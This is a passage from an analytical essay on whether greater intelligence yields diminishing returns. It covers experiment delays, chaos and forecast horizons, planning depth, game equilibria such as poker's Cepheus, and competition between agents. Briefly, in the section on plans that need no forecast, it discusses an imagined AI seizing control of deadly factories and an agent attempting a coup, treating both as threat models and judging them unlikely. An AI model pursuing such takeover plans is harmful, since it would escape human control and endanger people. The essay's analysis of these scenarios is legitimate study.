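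The simulations cover six scenarios, each with 100 real hypotheses. In two of the scenarios, ten important hypotheses need authorisation, which makes testing them 20 times slower in the digital case and 5 times slower in the physical one. The table shows the average time until an agent has found every improvement available to it.

| Scenario | Time per test | Duds per real hypothesis | Known at start | Time, β = 0.1 | Time, β = 0.9 | Time, β = 1 | Speed-up, 0.9 over 0.1 |
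|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0 | 70% | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 3 | 70% | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 10% | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 1 | 9 | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 100 | 9 | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 100 | 9 | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

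Intelligence helps little in the first scenario because even random choices often succeed. It helps much more when there are many duds, mainly because duds slow down the weaker agent. In the physical scenario, even an agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units of time, since it must make about nine successful tests in a row at 100 units each. Required delays reduce the stronger agent's advantage because both agents have to wait through them, however well they choose hypotheses.

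A ninefold speed-up is still large. If a physical test takes a month, the regular agent needs more than seven years and the superintelligent one about ten months.

The cap of 9 follows from the two values of β that Luuk chose. In the physical scenario, the superintelligent agent was 55 times faster than a weaker agent with a β of 0.009 and 82 times faster than one with a β of 0.0009. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so we can't tell from the model which comparison is relevant.

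Luuk describes the cap as independent of the environment's complexity, but this is true only if the regular agent keeps its skill as the problem gets harder. In the model, that agent spots the best hypothesis 10% of the time whether it has ten candidates or ten billion. That is hard to believe in drug discovery, where Luuk cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules. Suppose instead that the regular agent's β is always ten times r, while the stronger agent's stays at 0.9. The speed-up is about 82 when one hypothesis in a thousand is productive, and about 8,200 when one in 100,000 is. The stronger agent's skill may fall too, and if both fell in proportion, the cap would survive. The size of the advantage depends on whose skill falls faster, which is an empirical question.

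Ability also only selects the next test in this model. Luuk acknowledges that a real superintelligence might design tests that cover several hypotheses at once, or build instruments that make later tests faster. Luuk replies to the first possibility that more informative tests would reduce the number of tests needed only by a constant factor. The cracking example suggests otherwise, because the saving from well-designed tests there grows without limit as the required precision increases.

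Finally, the simulated agents accept a change only if it brings an immediate improvement, and they all end up at about the same level. A planner that saw that two changes were harmful separately but valuable together might reach a higher level. Luuk's model leaves out this advantage because it measures how quickly agents reach a shared finishing point.

### Experiments that take real time

The number of observations and the time they take are separate constraints. A laboratory with 27,000 identical coins could flip them all at once, but a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however many patients join it. Luuk gives typical times for drug research: days to weeks to make a compound, weeks to months for toxicity tests, years for clinical trials and decades for long-term effects.

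Running tests in parallel helps, but it gives up some of the benefit of choosing each test based on the last result. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* treats the number of rounds of questions as something to limit in its own right. The table shows the trade-off for the cracking threshold, assuming each test takes a year and the engineer spaces each round's tests evenly over the remaining range.

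| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 years |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 5 years |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 year |

An agent with money for 62 tests can finish in two years, while a poorer agent of equal ability needs much longer. No agent can finish in less than one year. Luuk objects that parallel testing often cannot shorten the decisive experiments, and that it requires resources and permissions an agent may not have. Both points are fair, but the simulation allows no parallel tests at all. If the nine successful tests in the physical scenario fell into three groups, and each test depended only on tests in earlier groups, a well-funded agent that chose its tests perfectly could finish in 300 units of time instead of about 900.

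Some delays in getting experimental results come from building equipment. Luuk cites the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012, as evidence that reasoning must wait for experiment. Much of that wait went into building a powerful enough collider, and better engineers or a larger budget might have shortened it. By contrast, a five-year survival rate takes five years to measure, and an agent can get an earlier answer only by finding an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts survival. Luuk points out that new methods of this kind also need testing. Testing a sign of five-year survival would normally take another five years, but if hospitals have already stored blood samples from earlier patients whose outcomes are known, a good enough analyst could check the sign without waiting.

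## Unpredictability and the useful length of a plan

An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still be unable to predict it far ahead. In a *chaotic* system, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. Several writers infer that chaos also limits how far ahead it is useful to plan.

### How far ahead a pinball is predictable

On the idealised pinball table that Heninger (2023) analysed, each bounce multiplies the distance between two nearby paths by at least 5.

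In general, if δ₀ is the initial error, then

error after time t = δ₀ · e^(λt)

where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the rate of growth. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest error the agent can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀ · e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast's horizon:

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

For the pinball, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. The table shows the horizon if the agent can tolerate an error of 2 cm, the radius of a disk.

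| Precision of the launch | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 bounces |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 bounces |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom's width) | 11.9 bounces |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, but adds only 4.3 bounces (ln 1,000 / ln 5). The added precision has to come from better instruments, because an agent that already knows the geometry gains nothing by thinking harder about the same measurement. A quantum-mechanical calculation doesn't help either, because the wave describing the ball's possible positions spreads at the same rate, until the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

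The formula applies to the path of a single ball. As Heninger and Johnson point out, the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the details are not. Someone who can't predict where a ball will be after twenty bounces may still be able to work out what share of balls escape before then. But in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

### Forecasting the weather

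Weather is the best-studied case. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional forecasting limit of about two weeks to a 1966 paper by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, so an error would be about seven times larger after two weeks.

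If errors of every size doubled every five days, measurements ten times as precise would extend forecasts by almost 17 days. Later simulations suggest a much smaller gain. In one, a tenfold cut in today's measurement errors extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

The usual explanation for a limit on forecasting is that small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose that halving the initial error extends a forecast by three days. If the growth rate is constant, each further halving adds another three days, without limit. But if each halving adds only half as much time as the one before, the extensions can never total more than six days, however good the instruments become. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a limit of this kind in 1969, and the term "butterfly effect" strictly refers to it.

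Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still detectably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in the recorded state.

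Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the right starting state, so these were not real forecasts. They showed that such states exist, but not that anyone could identify them in time. At four days, the adjustments reduced the error by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in another model, Pangu-Weather, so some of the benefit probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

A follow-up experiment strengthened that doubt. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, separately for each of 36 starting dates. A correction with only about 0.25% as many parameters as the model also cut the ten-day error by 86%. We therefore can't tell from the improved forecasts whether the original errors came from the starting state or the model. Using a different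 correction for each day of the forecast reduced the error further, but it also raised the risk that they were merely fitting the model to weather they already knew. They now regard the earlier evidence for a 30-day limit as less certain.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied why machine-learning models forecast so well. Pangu-Weather comes in four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0, although the 1-hour version reproduced the rapid growth of small errors more realistically. The 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors have more chances to accumulate. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a simple mathematical system with slow and fast variables. Leaving the fast variables out of the training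 data made errors in the slow ones grow about eight times more slowly. They conclude that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small-scale events without reproducing their chaotic behavior.

A forecaster may do better by ignoring detail, which makes limits hard to calculate in advance. Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Current neural networks use about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, but neural networks learn differently, so that limit doesn't apply to them. Researchers still don't know whether the atmosphere itself limits forecasts to two weeks or four.

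### Steering what nobody can forecast

A limit on forecasting matters most to an agent that must commit to its actions in advance. A pinball player who measures the ball's position to within 0.1 millimetres could keep it among the disks indefinitely by nudging it after every bounce, but for only about three bounces without corrections.

Engineers control many unstable systems this way. In a fusion reactor, fast control systems keep adjusting the magnetic field around the plasma, which would otherwise escape within milliseconds. A pendulum can even be kept balanced upside down without measurement or prediction, by vibrating its pivot fast enough.

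Critics of the pinball argument also point out that chaos can make a system easier to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment has a large effect later. But the agent has to know which push to give and must keep interacting with the system. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence the weather a little, for example by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require adjusting the interventions daily as new uncertainties grew.

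These examples of feedback show that it is possible to act effectively in a chaotic world. They are weaker evidence that superhuman planning would be valuable, because the success comes from reacting quickly rather than looking far ahead. A machine that could see and move the ball a thousand times a second might beat every human pinball player without planning any further ahead than they do.

### Why a shorter plan can be better

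Forecasts also go wrong because the agent's model is inaccurate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that an agent with a model learned from limited data may do better by planning fewer steps ahead, even with unlimited computation.

They distinguish the *evaluation horizon*, which is how far ahead results count, from the *planning horizon*, which is how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses a policy. If γ is the discount factor used in planning, the planning horizon H is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The agent has n observations of what each action does in each state, and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall in total reward compared with the best policy is at most

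(H_eval − H) + 2H² · √( ln(2·S·A·N/δ) / (2n) )

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and N is the number of policies that could turn out to be best at that planning horizon.

The term H_eval − H is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it disappears when the agent plans as far ahead as rewards are counted. The rest is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which shrinks with more data but grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon.

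It grows partly because N does. An agent that considers only the next reward has one sensible policy, as long as no two actions tie. An agent that looks far ahead has many, because the best one depends on where each action eventually leads. With ten states and two actions, N rises from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024 possible policies. When there are more policies to choose from, it is more likely that one looks best only because of errors in the model. Statisticians call the same problem *overfitting* when a complicated curve follows the noise in its data.

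Suppose results count for 100 steps, there are ten states and two actions, and we want 95% confidence. If N takes its largest possible value, the bound is lowest at a planning horizon of about 10 steps with 10,000 observations of each state-action pair, and at about 96 steps with a million, so a hundred times as much data supports plans about ten times as long. The bound is very loose, though. With 10,000 observations it still allows a shortfall of 95 out of a maximum reward of 100, so it explains why a middle horizon may be best but can't be used to choose one.

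Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, in which results counted for about 100 steps. For each environment, they collected data from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random steps. They estimated a model from the data, found the best policy for that model at various planning horizons, and tested each policy in the true environment. Performance was usually best at an intermediate horizon. The best discount factor averaged below 0.65, which corresponds to looking less than three steps ahead, and it rose with more data.

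They found the same pattern in a task where the agent had an accurate model but too little computing power to search it fully. The agent sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. A middle planning depth was best at all three sample counts, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

These results support the idea that planning beyond some horizon does harm, but that horizon depends on the agent. An agent with a better model or more computing power can usefully plan further ahead. An agent that looks further ahead than its rivals but knows no more than they do may do worse.

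### Planning depth in recent AI agents

Recent AI systems show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment, plans a few steps ahead, acts once and then plans again. On four simulated control tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. When the agent planned 20 steps ahead instead of its usual 6, its performance fell on three of the four tasks, by 8.8% to 85.8%. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every language model chose correct actions less often when it had to predict three steps at once instead of one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, describes how an agent's predictions drift away from what actually happens as errors compound.

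Replanning limits this drift. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller used a learned model to push a block to a target. It succeeded on an average of 33.7 out of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, and 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that language models using websites completed more tasks after revising their plans once based on what they had seen.

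Frequent replanning isn't always necessary. On well-defined data tasks, *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that planned one step at a time with agents that planned the whole task at the start and replanned only when something went wrong. The second group was as accurate as the first and used fewer tokens (the units of text a language model processes). In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared long and short plans in settings where the agent could see only part of its surroundings. The two approaches were about equally accurate, but long plans failed more often, and agents recovered from those failures efficiently only when they had good prior information about what they couldn't see.

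Looking ahead helps when early mistakes are hard to undo. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), language models answered questions by following links through a database of connected facts. Choosing whichever link looked best at each step worked worse as the required chain grew longer. The researchers then added tempting links that led nowhere useful, and every strategy failed after a wrong first choice. When the researchers forced the first choice to be correct, all the strategies performed equally well. The database doesn't change unpredictably while a model searches it, so long plans go out of date much less there than in the physical world.

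Planning further ahead can stop helping even when the future is known. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) studies a battery that earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. With perfect knowledge of future prices, foresight beyond a certain horizon still adds no profit. If the battery can fill and empty several times before next week, next week's prices barely affect what it should do today.

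In a simulated epidemic, planning further ahead made even less difference. The controller in *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) adjusted restrictions to balance health and economic costs, and replanned as it went. Planning 35 days ahead gave the lowest total cost, but the total varied by less than 0.15% across all the horizons tested. Hospitals were already under so much pressure that even a one-week plan imposed restrictions immediately, and longer plans only improved the timing of the reopening. The result might have been different if the simulation had started before the outbreak was visible.

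### Barak and Edelman's middle zone

Barak and Edelman argue that the returns to information-processing skill diminish as the time horizon lengthens. They sketch a graph in which the uncertainty that no agent can remove and the skill needed to predict as well as possible both rise with the horizon. Beyond some finite horizon, the system is unpredictable, and even the most sophisticated agent does no better than simple rules of thumb, which take only limited skill to apply.

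Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer well enough, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer. He says effort helps most in the "Goldilocks zone" between them. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its largest advantage in a similar middle zone, on tasks such as designing a bridge.

The horizon formula gives a simple version of this zone. Suppose one pinball player can launch the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and another to within 0.1 micrometres. Both can predict the first three bounces, only the more precise player can predict the next four, and after that neither can predict anything. The more precise player has an advantage only on those four bounces, but would win every time if the prize depended on the sixth bounce.

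The formula is harder to apply to companies or countries. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that they don't use "chaotic" in its full technical sense, and they don't estimate how fast errors grow in a market or a political campaign. Calendar time alone is a poor guide to how far ahead one can plan. According to AI Impacts, chaotic activity in neurons becomes unpredictable in less than a second, while the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle may stay predictable for 100,000 years or more. A person can still keep an appointment made a month ago, even though their neurons are unpredictable from one second to the next.

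In his reply on the AI Impacts page, Heninger agrees that the marginal benefit of intelligence declines when a system is chaotic. But he denies that the best possible performance then takes little skill, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is itself difficult. He thinks Barak and Edelman show that the gap between a superintelligence and a person may be smaller than we might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

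Barak and Edelman predict that planning has diminishing returns, not that it is useless, so the objection that arguments from chaos would also rule out human success has less force here. But their position requires a stronger claim, that people have already found most of the regularities a long-range planner could use. Chaos theory doesn't establish this, since it shows that some things are unpredictable but not how many predictable things people have missed.

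A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that they have to show that no long-range strategy would give an AI a large advantage, whereas an AI would need only one that does. This objection would be fair if they claimed that AI could never gain much from such strategies. But they make a weaker claim about where AI's advantage is likely to lie, and a single exception would not refute it.

### Plans that do not need a forecast

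A planner can also choose plans that work whatever happens. A couple planning an outdoor wedding for next June can't predict whether it will rain, but they can hire a tent. Similarly, professional pinball players keep the ball away from the disks. If one action leads to chaos and another reliably brings a good result, an agent can choose the reliable one without being able to predict where the other would lead.

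Good decisions don't always require good predictions. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (2026) gives conditions under which a model that predicts the wrong results still leads to exactly the same actions as a perfect one. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned model on one navigation task. The version with the least accurate one-step predictions was by far the best at reaching distant goals. How accurately an agent predicts may therefore be a poor measure of how well it can plan.

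Some imagined AI strategies depend on impossible forecasts. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. Such a plan is absurd because chaos prevents any agent from predicting so long a chain of small effects.

A plan is much more likely to succeed if the agent can check each step and retry the ones that fail. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. With one attempt per step, the plan succeeds about 11% of the time. With up to two attempts per step it succeeds about 66% of the time, and with up to three, about 92%. The agent's forecasts don't have to improve for this to happen. But the agent must be able to try again, which is usually possible after a failed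 experiment but rarely after a failed coup.

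## Rivals and inventions that make the environment more complex

The limits described so far would hold even if thinking used no resources. But it takes energy, time or money, so extra ability can stop being worthwhile well before performance reaches its ceiling. Seoane and Solé (2017), in *Information theory, predictability, and the emergence of complex life*, modelled this trade-off to explain why complex life exists even though bacteria need so little and multiply so fast.

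### Guessing bits to survive

An environment in the model is a string of m random bits, and the creatures in it, called guessers, live by predicting them. Each guess costs c and each correct guess earns r. A guesser survives if the share of bits it gets right is greater than

α = c/r

If α is below 0.5, blind guessing is enough.

An n-guesser carries a pattern of n bits that suits its environment. It guesses the most common bit first, then the bit that most often follows that one, and so on. After a mistake, it goes back to the start of the pattern. A 1-guesser always guesses the most common bit. In a long string that alternates between 0 and 1, a 1-guesser is right half the time, a 2-guesser 75% of the time and a 10-guesser 95%. If α is 0.6, the 1-guesser starves in this environment, while the other two do well.

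Random strings contain patterns only by accident, and these patterns help guessers more in short strings. On average, a 1-guesser gets 69% of the bits right in strings of 5 bits, 62% in strings of 10 and 54% in strings of 100. With α at 0.6, a 1-guesser can survive only in strings of up to 15 bits. Longer guessers do better at every finite length, but on an endless random string every guesser gets half the bits right. Seoane and Solé conclude that whenever α is above 0.5, there are environments where simple guessers die out and complex ones survive.

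Complex guessers don't win everywhere, though. In one simulation, guessers of one to four bits competed for 100 places, and longer guessers had to earn proportionally more before they could reproduce. After 10,000 rounds, simple guessers dominated the short strings, where a complex guesser's extra correct bits did not make up for the higher amount it had to earn. Complex guessers dominated the longer strings. Most places in the longest strings were empty because no guesser could predict enough to survive.

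Correct predictions can also deplete an environment. In another version of the model, a bit that a guesser has predicted correctly yields nothing for a while. With α at 0.575, a 1-guesser survives only in strings of 5 to 17 bits, because it exhausts shorter strings and can't predict enough of longer ones.

### The cost and value of learning in animals

In *Naturalism and teleology*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2012) proposed the *environmental complexity thesis*, that the function of cognition is to help an agent "deal with environmental complexity". The example of the guessers supports a qualified version of this thesis. Complexity favours a better predictor only if it contains patterns that the predictor can find and the benefit of using them exceeds the resources needed to find them.

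Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, worked out when it pays an animal to use information at all. Their example is a jellyfish that can either flee all the time or flee only when it senses a predator. They define complexity, γ, as the expected cost of always fleeing divided by the expected cost of never fleeing. Sensing pays if

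γ × P(stays put when safe) − P(misses a predator) > cost of the sensor

where the cost is in the same units as the rest. Suppose that fleeing needlessly costs a tenth as much as missing a predator, and that a free sensor is right 69% of the time. If predators are present 10% of the time, γ is 0.9 and the sensor is worth using. If they are present half the time, γ is only 0.1, and the jellyfish does better to ignore the sensor and always flee. A jellyfish that flees at the faintest signal may still gain from sensing at moderate values of γ. What matters in this model is whether different situations call for different actions, and how much is at stake when they do.

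Experiments on animals give mixed results on whether better learning has drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning that lived as long as ordinary wasps and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning ability drifted back down once the selective breeding stopped. Fruit flies bred for better learning, however, became weaker competitors, according to *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete for Limited Rich Food in Drosophila melanogaster*. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence of consistent behavioral differences?* cites an experiment in which grasshoppers that learned better also grew faster.

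Evidence across species is less direct. Lyon notes in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists treat the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are, but warns that the number alone is not always a reliable guide to how complex the bacterium's behaviour is.

### What an unbeatable opponent leaves to win

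A string of bits does not change its contents to frustrate a guesser, but an opponent may. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. You win a penny if the choices match and lose one if they differ. If you choose heads with probability p and your opponent does so with probability q, your expected gain per round is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

When q is 0.5, this is zero whatever you do, so a superintelligence and a child would have the same average against an opponent who flips a fair coin. An opponent who chooses heads 60% of the time loses 0.2 pennies per round on average to anyone who always chooses heads. But always choosing heads is predictable too, and an opponent who notices could win a penny every round.

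Flipping a fair coin is the *equilibrium* strategy here. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Every game with two players and a finite number of moves has one if players may randomise. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, all equilibria give the same expected result, called the game's *value*. No player can expect to gain more than that value against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players, where two may combine against the third, or to negotiations in which both sides can gain.

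The best-measured case is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. A University of Alberta team announced in 2015 that it had essentially solved the game, and *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the fuller account. The team's program played against itself. For each possible action, it kept a running total of how much better that action would have done than its actual play. It chose actions in proportion to these totals and reset any negative total to zero. It produced a strategy called Cepheus after 1,579 passes through the whole game, which took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

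A strategy's *exploitability* is how far it falls short of the game's value against the opponent best able to beat it. Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the standard unit of stakes), so no opponent, however intelligent, can win more than that from it on average. Someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands and still be unable to distinguish so small an edge from luck.

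Cepheus also shows how much the benefit of ability depends on who is playing. The table gives earlier programs' losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to its worst-case opponent | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris 2008 narrowly beat professional players. A player who moved from its level to perfect play would gain only 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Cepheus, so further skill brings little benefit against that opponent. But an opponent designed to exploit Polaris could win 235 thousandths per hand, more than ten times what Cepheus wins from it. Cepheus plays safely and forgoes most of that gain. Winning that much is hard in practice, because the 235 figure assumes an opponent who knows Polaris's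 whole strategy in advance, and a real one would have to learn it from the cards and bets it sees.

People lose more to Cepheus than the programs did. Bowling and colleagues let visitors play it on a website, and even the best fifth of the regular players lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A professional typically hopes to win 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player.

A small edge can still decide a long contest. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so Polaris would finish ahead of Cepheus in about 48% of 100-hand matches, but almost never in a match of a million hands. Hutter raised the similar possibility that a tiny lead in intelligence might determine who survives in a society of near-optimal agents. He compared this to races won by a split second, but admitted that the analogy was weak.

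The cap also requires an opponent who has found the equilibrium. Nobody has calculated an equilibrium for a war or a market, so a low ceiling there would need a different explanation from the one for Cepheus.

### Competition as a source of complexity

Opponents who are still learning make the environment more complex, because each improvement gives the other side a new problem. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated four-legged and humanoid agents on four simple contests, such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents also earned rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. After that, they were rewarded only for the result of the contest. They learned to block, duck, tackle and fool their opponents, although they were never directly rewarded for these skills.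 The researchers concluded that behaviour can become far more complex than the bare environment, because competitors add complexity.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment that shows the process in stages. Hiders earned a point when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned one when they could see a hider. The agents could move walls, boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so. At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters, and 10 million games after that, the hiders learned to move the ramps far away and lock them there.

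The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but they had underestimated how much there was to discover in the small world they had designed. By 380 million games, the seekers had found that they could climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

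Baker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the range of strategies is "inherently bounded" and probably ends with these six stages. Fewer stages appeared when they varied the arena less. *Neural MMO* (2019), which introduced a game world for large numbers of agents, calls competition a "curriculum magnifier", meaning that it multiplies whatever complexity the environment can support. Competition therefore adds very little in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe.

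### Training environments for language models

Researchers have recently studied whether simple training environments limit what language models learn. This question is about how much ability an agent acquires, not how much the agent benefits from it.

*SPIRAL* (2025) reported that models that played simple text games against themselves became better at general reasoning, while training against fixed opponents failed. In *GameSmith* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues then started with tic-tac-toe, a simple poker game and a negotiation game, and had a language model write 26 more. A larger model played these games against itself, and a small one learned from records of the games.

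The small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 59.1% when the records covered 4 families of games to 63.5% when they covered 23, with the number of records held constant. With all 29 families, the score climbed until the model had about 1,000 records, then stayed flat. It reached 64.9% when the model went on to play the same games against itself. More games and a better training method each raised the score past a point where more records had stopped helping.

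Other studies also found that variety matters more than volume. *RLVE* (2025) compared training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and found that each increase improved results in 50 environments not used in training, even though a single environment could already generate unlimited data. Returns eventually diminish. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from none to about 2,000 environments raised the average score from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500.

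The kind of complexity also matters. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. Skills carried over best from environments that gave the model a lot of information to process and required long plans, while realism made little difference. A puzzle about pushing a box around a grid prepared the model for simulated laboratory work better than a household simulation did. With only four environments, this could be a coincidence, but the model's performance in other environments also improved when the researchers added irrelevant details to what it saw during training.

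Too much complexity can make an environment less useful to learn from. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate language models to predict different elementary cellular automata, the same family of rules that Hernández-Orallo used, and then tested them on reasoning tasks and chess moves. Models trained on uniform or repetitive patterns did worse, as did many trained on highly chaotic ones. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) offers a reason short rules can teach so much. An observer with too little computing power to run the rules forward needs a longer description to predict equally well, just as a chess player needs to know far more than the rulebook contains.

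Self-play can also go wrong. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) studied models that invent their own problems and found that rewards could keep rising while the amount of learnable structure in the problems fluctuated or collapsed. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), still lists the relation between an environment's complexity and the abilities agents acquire in it as an open question.

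### When the ceiling moves

Every ceiling in these experiments holds for a fixed set of actions. Box surfing did not raise the ceiling in hide-and-seek, since the seekers could have done it from the start. Outside a simulation, agents can also invent tools, which add new responses to Ashby's table. If A is the set of actions an agent has now and A′ contains those and some others, then for an agent without rivals

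ceiling with A′ ≥ ceiling with A

because the agent can always ignore the new actions.

An invention can break an equilibrium that no amount of skill at the old game could beat, but the advantage may last only until a rival adapts. Suppose a player of matching pennies builds a device that shows the opponent's coin before the player has to choose. The player's expected gain rises from zero to a penny per round, even against a perfectly random opponent. If the opponent then finds a way to shield the coin, the gain returns to zero.

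The ceiling depends on how much time we allow, because new tools take time to make. Over an afternoon, a general can use only the available radios and trucks, but over twenty years the ceiling also depends on what the general's country could design and build. A study that finds little room for improvement with today's tools has measured the short-term ceiling and may provide little evidence about the long-term one. Hutter thought the real world was vastly richer than chess, and possibly without limit, but he conceded that the argument is hard to make rigorous.

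Some of these improvements need slow physical work. Even in Hutter's scenario of accelerating machine intelligence, factories have to manufacture the faster computers. Suppose an invention takes D years to design and B years to build, and a better planner designs s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

(D + B) / (D/s + B)

which can never exceed 1 + D/B. If a power station takes one year to design and two to build, even instant design would make the project only 1.5 times as fast. If a device takes three years to design and a month to build, the limit is 37. Software takes almost no time to build, so there the limit nearly disappears, unless the program needs slow experiments of the kind that drug research does.

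The formula assumes that the better planner builds the same thing in the same way. The planner might instead choose a design that is faster to build, or start by building machines that speed up later construction, as Hutter expected. Slow construction limits how fast the ceiling can rise, but not how high it can eventually go. Slow construction also gives rivals time to respond, since a half-built factory is much easier to notice than a new program.

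## Returns to playing strength in board games

In a board game the rules and pieces stay fixed, so an experimenter can give a program more computing time, change nothing else, and count the extra points it wins. Outside games, a planner's tools, resources and rivals often change together, which makes it hard to tell how much its ability contributed to a result.

### The Elo scale

Chess players and programs have *Elo ratings*, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score of a match. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If A's rating is D points higher than B's, then

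A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 100 rating points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so A should score 1/1.56, or 64%, of the game points. Over a hundred games, that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. With a gap of 400 rating points, A should score 91%, ten times as much as B.

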